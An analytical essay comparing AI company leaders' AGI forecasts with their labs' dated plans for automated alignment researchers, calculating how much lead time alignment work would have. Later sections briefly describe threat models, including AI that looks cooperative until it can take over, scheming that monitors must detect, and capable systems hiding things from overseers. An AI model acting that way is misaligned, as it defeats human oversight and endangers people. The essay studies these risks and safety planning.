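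The test sets a high standard for originality, since almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed it. It is easier than it sounds in one respect, because the system would start with important parts of the answer. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that gravity bends light. But a system might fail because it had too little training data, since the surviving text from before 1912 is a small fraction of what developers use to train a modern model. Passing would be strong evidence of creativity in physics, but not of the other abilities that Hassabis's definition covers.

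### One year, several meanings

In the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser separates how wide a system's range is from how good it is at each task, two questions that people often combine. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early chatbots were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do many things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, thinks today's models still fall short and says a truly intelligent system should learn from much less data.

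Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all expect AGI to be both broad and highly capable, but they differ in how much of each they require. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, AGI doesn't need to make any discoveries, because most paid work doesn't involve them. Taken literally, though, the definition includes physical work such as nursing and construction, which Astra can't do. Amodei's definition requires Nobel-level ability but not a body, as long as the system can direct equipment through a computer. Hassabis's requires everything the human mind can do, including originality as rare as Einstein's.

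Suppose in 2027 a company releases a system that does nearly all office work better and more cheaply than people but never produces an important new idea. Many people at OpenAI would call that AGI. Amodei probably wouldn't call it powerful AI, and Hassabis wouldn't call it AGI. Now suppose the system solves famous problems in mathematics and biology but needs someone to check every invoice it writes. It would be closer to Amodei's definition than to OpenAI's, and Hassabis still wouldn't call it AGI.

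Brockman could therefore be right that AGI arrived in 2026, Amodei that powerful AI will arrive in 2027, and Hassabis that AGI will arrive in 2029, without disagreeing about how fast AI is improving. Amodei's forecast would still be much more aggressive than Hassabis's, because a Nobel-level system that can work alone for weeks is almost what Hassabis describes.

OpenAI's own definition has also varied. Constantin gives it as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which drops both autonomy and economic value. Altman once spoke of "magic intelligence in the sky", according to Futurism. Astra doesn't seem to meet the charter's standard. In November 2026 OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed to finish most research tasks of a few hours. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra did only what Goertzel could do alone, but faster, and that it lacked a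 creative spark. Astra plausibly meets Altman's looser standard from February 2025, which was human level in many fields.

### How the forecasts that have come due turned out

Few of these forecasts have passed their deadlines, and some have no deadline. Altman's remarks in December 2024 and January 2025 gave no year for AGI. AGI arriving late wouldn't prove Amodei's October 2024 forecast wrong, because he said it could take much longer. All of Hassabis's ranges since 2025 end in 2028 or later.

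In August 2023, Amodei thought that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. This was the first of the forecasts to reach its deadline, and it came true, at least by text. But the test was easy, so the result is little evidence about forecasts of Nobel-level AI. In January 2025 he again gave a timeline of two to three years, this time for a much more capable system.

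The leaders' shorter-term forecasts about particular abilities are easier to score. Altman predicted that agents might join the workforce in 2025. Coding agents did spread that year, but large-scale use came later. Even at OpenAI, the total running time of researchers' agents didn't overtake the staff's working time until about June 2026. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. Neither was true of the software industry as a whole by those dates, though he later said that the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic.

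Altman's predictions about science were more accurate. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find new insights. In October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 showed only "tiny glimmers" of new science and that there was a chance GPT-6 could "really do it". According to Fried, Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. A more impressive result came in September 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman told Fortune that he hadn't expected this so soon.

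Both men expected AI to change ordinary work sooner than it did, while Altman was, if anything, too cautious about mathematics. This is a reason to be more sceptical of early dates for OpenAI's kind of AGI, which depends on a wide range of ordinary work, than of early dates for AI that makes discoveries.

### Commercial motives and inside knowledge

All three leaders benefit if investors, customers and governments believe that AGI is close. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of data-centre commitments make little sense unless AI becomes far more valuable. According to ifanr's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese account of a *TIME* cover story, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public by August 2026, OpenAI with annualised revenue of about $40 billion and Anthropic with more than $65 billion. Hassabis has Alphabet's resources, but Isomorphic Labs, which he founded, raised $2.1 billion from outside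 investors in May 2026.

When Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Futurism commented that this suited his business pitch that OpenAI could deliver if it got more money and computing power. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it, and that the term helps executives avoid accountability while collecting investment and public money.

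For some years OpenAI had a contractual reason to care how AGI was defined. Its 2023 deals gave Microsoft exclusive rights until OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*. An easier definition could have let OpenAI end those rights sooner. Microsoft reportedly had its own definition, a system capable of generating $100 billion in profit, which would have made ending them early much harder. That provision no longer exists, so it can't explain what Brockman said about Astra, although he was launching a product at the time.

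Early dates can serve political aims as well. In the submission that forecast powerful AI by early 2027, Anthropic asked for stricter controls on chip exports and much more electricity for American AI. Both requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. But early dates also strengthen the case for regulating AI companies, which their leaders don't always want. In the interview where he shortened his forecast, Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

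The leaders don't always raise expectations. In January 2025, Altman told people to lower theirs when rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly made a breakthrough towards superintelligence. Amodei has been careful with money, which fits his uncertainty. He told Patel that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought computing power as though his fastest forecast were certain and growth then came a year late. A company's spending is better evidence of its beliefs than its leader's interviews, and Anthropic's spending suggests that it takes the early dates seriously without relying on them.

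Their defenders can reply that the leaders know things outsiders don't, because they see models months before release and experiments that may never become products. The Navier–Stokes result, for example, came from a system that the public couldn't use. If Hassabis has seen similar progress inside Google, he could have sound reasons for his October revision that he can't yet share.

This is a good reply for forecasts of the next few months, but a weaker one for forecasts two or three years ahead. A company's unreleased models show where AI is now, not how hard the remaining problems will be. Altman had as much access to OpenAI's systems as anyone, but the Navier–Stokes result still surprised him. Someone with no access can also reach the same date, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did in 2005 when he predicted human-level AI for around 2029, which is within Hassabis's current range.

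Motives can't easily explain the direction of the revisions. A leader who only wanted to attract investment could always say AGI was three years away, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off to check. Amodei's forecasts in 2023 and January 2025 loosely fit that pattern, but he has since let his date come closer, and Hassabis has brought his forward. Surveyed AI researchers, most of whom have no company to promote, also brought their median date much closer between 2022 and 2023. But they remained much more cautious than the leaders. In one survey of about 2,700 researchers, cited by Longterm Wiki, the combined estimate gave only a 10% chance that AI would surpass people by 2027.

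## How the planned dates line up with the AGI forecasts

The leaders' latest dated forecasts for AGI, or something like it, fall within 19 months of OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, some before it and some after. The order matters because an automated researcher that arrives after AGI can't help anyone prepare for it. The table shows the plans and forecasts on one timeline.

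| Date | Planned | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI starts its four-year alignment goal | OpenAI thinks superintelligence could arrive "this decade" |
| Mid-2025 | Leike's team has techniques it trusts for aligning an automated researcher | |
| Mid-2026 | Leike's automated alignment researcher is mostly finished | |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's research intern (OpenAI says it met this target) | Brockman thinks AGI has arrived |
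| December 2026 | | Altman expects OpenAI to declare AGI internally by now |
| Early 2027 | Anthropic's automated attack investigations and internal monitoring | Anthropic's earliest date for automating top research teams; start of Amodei's range for powerful AI |
| July 2027 | OpenAI's original deadline for solving superintelligence alignment; Anthropic's security upgrade | |
| Early 2028 | | End of Amodei's range; Altman's early superintelligence |
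| March 2028 | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | |
| October 2028 to October 2029 | | Hassabis's range for AGI |
| 2030 | | Google DeepMind's safety researchers find powerful AI plausible by now; Altman expects "extraordinarily capable" models |

The last date in the planned column is March 2028. The column's only date for solving alignment is July 2027, which OpenAI set for a team it has since dissolved.

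### Calculating the lead time

The useful quantity is how much time would be left over if AI systems did the alignment work and AGI then arrived on the forecast date:

lead time = AGI date − date the automated researcher is ready − time its alignment work takes.

A positive result means the work is finished before AGI arrives. Nobody knows how long the work would take, so the simplest first step is to set that term to zero, which gives the longest possible lead time.

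Hassabis's forecast leaves the most time between OpenAI's automated researcher, planned for March 2028, and AGI. Two to three years from October 2026, when he spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, is October 2028 to October 2029, or 7 to 19 months after the planned date. If AGI arrived in early 2027 instead, it would come about a year before the automated researcher. The next table gives the gap in months for Altman's and Amodei's forecasts as well, and shows how it changes if the automated researcher is six or twelve months late.

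| Forecast | AGI date | Researcher in March 2028 | Six months late | Twelve months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | October 2028 to October 2029 | +7 to +19 | +1 to +13 | −5 to +7 |
| Amodei, January 2026, at the earliest | January 2027 to January 2028 | −14 to −2 | −20 to −8 | −26 to −14 |
| Amodei, February 2026, a 50/50 hunch | February 2027 to February 2029 | −13 to +11 | −19 to +5 | −25 to −1 |
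| Altman, February 2026, early superintelligence | About February 2028 | −1 | −7 | −13 |
| Altman, August 2026, AGI inside OpenAI | December 2026 | −15 | −21 | −27 |

Altman has spoken about timing since then, but hasn't given a date that would fit in the table. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast released on December 6. He had said in July that we were already in it.

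A month of alignment work uses up as much lead time as a month of delay. Leike's 2023 timetable allowed about a year for the automated researcher to help align something much smarter than itself. If that was a good estimate, the last column applies even if OpenAI is on time, and only Hassabis's forecast leaves any time to spare, with seven months on his latest date. If the researcher is also a year late, then even on Hassabis's dates AGI arrives 5 to 17 months before the work is done.

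### How the order changed at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 plan put the automated researcher first, then the solution to superintelligence alignment, then superintelligence. If superintelligence had arrived at the end of 2029, the solution would have been ready 29 months earlier.

The automated researcher is now due eight months after its work was supposed to be complete. If Altman's February 2026 remark is right, early forms of superintelligence will arrive at about the same time as the researcher.

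Leike told Filan in an interview that if the automated alignment researcher arrived late, the danger would too. This is reassuring only if both are delayed, but OpenAI's AGI forecasts haven't moved later since 2023, and Altman's have moved earlier.

The 2028 system is a general AI researcher, and people are already using weaker systems for alignment, so OpenAI could say that the two plans are about different things. But a general researcher is not obviously easier to build than one that specialises in alignment, and OpenAI hasn't said what it expects to have learned about alignment before March 2028. In September it described the system as one that would advance "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision, so the alignment work may well happen while the same system makes models more capable.

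### Working backwards for Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Nobody can calculate a lead time for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because neither has said when it expects to have an automated alignment researcher. Readers have to turn the equation round and ask when one would be needed:

latest ready date = AGI date − time the alignment work takes.

If Anthropic's automated researcher needs a year to work before AGI arrives, Amodei's earliest forecast range means the company needs it between January 2026 and January 2027, and most of that period has passed. Anthropic's agents can already find fixes for well-understood alignment failures when they have a benchmark to aim for. Whether the company is on time depends on whether those agents count as the automated researcher. Its August experiment is better evidence on this than anything in its roadmap.

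There is an added difficulty with Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. A system that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams would be an automated researcher, and it would also come close to Amodei's description of powerful AI. If one system is both, the two dates in the equation cancel out:

lead time = −(time the alignment work takes).

Anthropic would then have to do all of that work when powerful AI already exists. It might still succeed, since it could keep the system in a secure environment and use it mainly for alignment. But the safety of this arrangement would depend on monitoring and security, and the security upgrade isn't due until July 2027.

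Combining Hassabis's range with a year of work gives a date between October 2027 and October 2028 for Google DeepMind. None of its published plans mention an automated researcher by then. Its 2025 safety plan is instead based on the assumptions that AI's abilities will improve fairly smoothly and that AI will speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates. If both assumptions hold, there is no single handover and safety work can keep up at every step, so lead time is the wrong thing to measure. If either fails, outsiders won't have a missed deadline as a warning.

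### Problems with the comparison

The AGI dates in the table rest on different definitions of AGI. Altman's December 2026 date gives OpenAI's plan a lead time of −15 months, but that doesn't necessarily make the plan too late. In November, OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most research tasks of a few hours by themselves, and people could still supervise a system like that even if it were called AGI. Nobody at the three companies has forecast when systems will become too capable for people to check, which is the date that matters for alignment. Hassabis's definition of AGI probably comes closest to describing such a system, because a system with every human cognitive ability could do alignment research as well as people can, and could presumably also hide things from them.

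The subtraction also treats the AGI date as fixed, when the automated researcher would itself bring AGI closer. Suppose that when the researcher arrives, *C* months of capabilities work remain before AGI and *A* months of alignment work remain, both at the old pace. If the researcher makes the first go *s* times as fast and the second *r* times as fast, then

lead time = *C*/*s* − *A*/*r*.

Suppose that, without an automated researcher, capabilities work would take 24 months and alignment work 18, so alignment would finish six months earlier. An automated researcher that speeds up both fourfold cuts that lead to six weeks (6 − 4.5 months). If it speeds up capabilities fourfold but alignment only twofold, alignment finishes three months late. A general researcher can therefore shorten the lead even when it helps both kinds of work equally, and six weeks is very little time for a company to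 notice a bad result, let alone for a government to respond to one.

For the same reason, the columns for a late researcher may be too pessimistic. If AGI depends on automated research, a delay to one delays the other. But this applies only to the company that is late, so a six-month delay at OpenAI wouldn't delay Google.

A missed date could also be good news if OpenAI held back its automated researcher for safety, though the delay would still appear in the table as a loss of 6 or 12 months. In September, Fortune reported Altman saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. On the December podcast, he said he was not very confident that OpenAI could "push the button on full RSI" without something going wrong for people, and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it may go. He found this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

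Outsiders can't tell caution from failure without knowing whether the company also slowed its capabilities work. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the computing power moved to other models. That kind of delay uses up lead time without making AGI arrive later, whereas an industry-wide slowdown would move the AGI dates too. Amodei has also called for a slowdown, telling CBS News in September that the exponential rate of progress was a "warning sign" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). None of the leaders has said how much such a slowdown would delay AGI.

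### Can the alignment work start before the danger?

OpenAI admitted in 2022 that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be dangerous if badly aligned. In that case, a company would have almost no lead time, however well it planned. Carlsmith takes up this problem in the 2025 essay. He calls the goal an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts. He thinks there is "a real shot" at getting one safely and "a lot of ways we can fail".

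Carlsmith bases his hope on dividing the research into two kinds. Empirical alignment research consists of experiments, such as training a model to deceive and checking whether a monitor catches it. These give fairly clear feedback, so people can tell good work from bad. Conceptual research addresses questions that experts disagree about and no experiment settles, such as what would count as good evidence that a superintelligence is safe. Carlsmith argues that AI systems should automate the empirical research first, and that the results would then help with the conceptual research. For example, experiments might produce better ways of detecting scheming, which would make it safer to trust AI systems with the harder questions.

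If he is right, the count should start well before March 2028, because OpenAI's intern can already run experiments under direction. Counting from September 2026, Hassabis's forecast leaves 25 to 37 months before AGI, and Amodei's earliest range leaves 4 to 16. If the alignment work takes a year, it would finish 13 to 25 months before AGI on Hassabis's forecast, and between 8 months after AGI and 4 months before it on Amodei's. This is probably the best case for the companies' dates, but it assumes that the intern could make as much alignment progress in a year as a much better system was expected to make.

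It also assumes that the empirical and conceptual parts can be cleanly separated. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that people judge badly. This involves deciding which directions deserve more computing power and whether the research as a whole covers enough ground. Experiments could score well individually and still miss the important question. Anthropic's 2026 experiments are consistent with this concern, since people chose the problems and the agents converged on a few popular methods.

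One reader of Carlsmith's essay also pointed out that developers can ultimately check capabilities research against measures that are hard to dispute, such as revenue or, later, the world's output of chips and electricity. The final check on alignment research is human judgement, which may be faulty. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure is permanent. The reader concluded that capabilities research might, for logical reasons, be easier to automate, however much effort goes into automating alignment.

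That objection is strong for the last step, when a mistake could be permanent, but weaker before then, because smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face incident, give developers feedback. People find it hard to judge how much developers can learn from these failures about a far more capable system.

Another reader argued that developers will automate long tasks by rewarding AI systems for long-term human approval, and that the systems will do work that looks good until they can take over and secure the reward for themselves. The reader thought this would be good enough for most kinds of work but not for alignment, because nobody can penalise a system for a takeover after it has happened. Carlsmith granted that current methods might prove inadequate for any sophisticated intellectual work, but wasn't sure whether the reader meant to include capabilities research. If the methods fail for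 capabilities research too, AGI comes later and the lead time doesn't shrink, so the objection is serious only if they work for capabilities and fail for alignment.

### Forecasts from outside the companies

Independent forecasters disagree far more than the three leaders do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Either date would give OpenAI's automated researcher about two decades to work on alignment.

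These dates are for a demanding milestone. The system must be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It can cost no more than five times as much as the professionals. The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists. A system that was superhuman at AI research but poor at one profession would not qualify, though it could be very dangerous.

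The medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. If it does, experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the lead time could be much shorter even by this cautious panel's estimates.

The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before the summer's incidents and the autumn's mathematical results. Some of its short-term forecasts already looked slow. Experts expected that by the end of the year, the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. Reaching eight hours from Mythos Preview's level takes about 1.4 doublings, or about seven months if task length doubles every five months.

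The forecasts at the other extreme come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when what they call a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Roughly, this means a company would rather keep its AI researchers than all its human ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. On November 10, all of the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

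Their main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at about 1.7 times, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Anthropic's own threshold for automated research is also about twice the historical rate. In October, by contrast, Google had reported no significant overall speed-up.

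Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and the results straddle OpenAI's target:

- Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.
- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

The superhuman researcher is a higher standard than OpenAI's automated researcher, so if it arrived in 2027, OpenAI's March 2028 date would look late. The earlier arrival would not lengthen the lead time for alignment. If the researcher arrived in July 2027 and AI that could do all white-collar work followed in December, alignment work would have five months. Lifland and colleagues say companies are "not on track" to align such a researcher, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international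 agreement.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts quickly, which is a reason for some caution. In August it reported that its forecasts had barely changed and that the world was moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the project inferred in November. The project has not settled on an explanation for the error. Its forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so they are closer to estimates of how fast AI could technically advance than to predictions of what companies will do.

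Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz concludes that, whichever forecast is best, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if progress takes longer. OpenAI's March 2028 target does poorly on the first criterion. Google DeepMind's undated approach is better suited to both, as long as its safeguards are good enough when it needs them.

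### What outside scorecards say

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its summer 2025 index called the industry "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals", because companies said they would reach AGI within the decade but none scored above a D for existential safety. One reviewer wrote that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". According to The Independent, the winter edition said the gap between the companies' ambitions and their plans for control was widening.

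The grades had hardly improved by July 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), existential safety was still the industry's weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for it and Google DeepMind got a D, although Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ and the other two companies each got a C. Reviewers doubted that interpretability and reading a model's written reasoning would be enough, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

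Seven outside reviewers graded the companies using 37 indicators. They relied largely on public documents, reporting and a survey that five of the nine companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company might therefore get little credit for a good plan it kept private. The index doesn't calculate a lead time, so its verdict on how well timelines and plans match is a matter of judgement. Still, OpenAI's dated target for an automated researcher did not put it ahead of Anthropic, which has no such target.

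The July index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. Those pledges affect the lead time because a pause is the main way for a company to get more time if alignment work is running late and AGI is close. A company that pauses alone gains less time if its competitors carry on.
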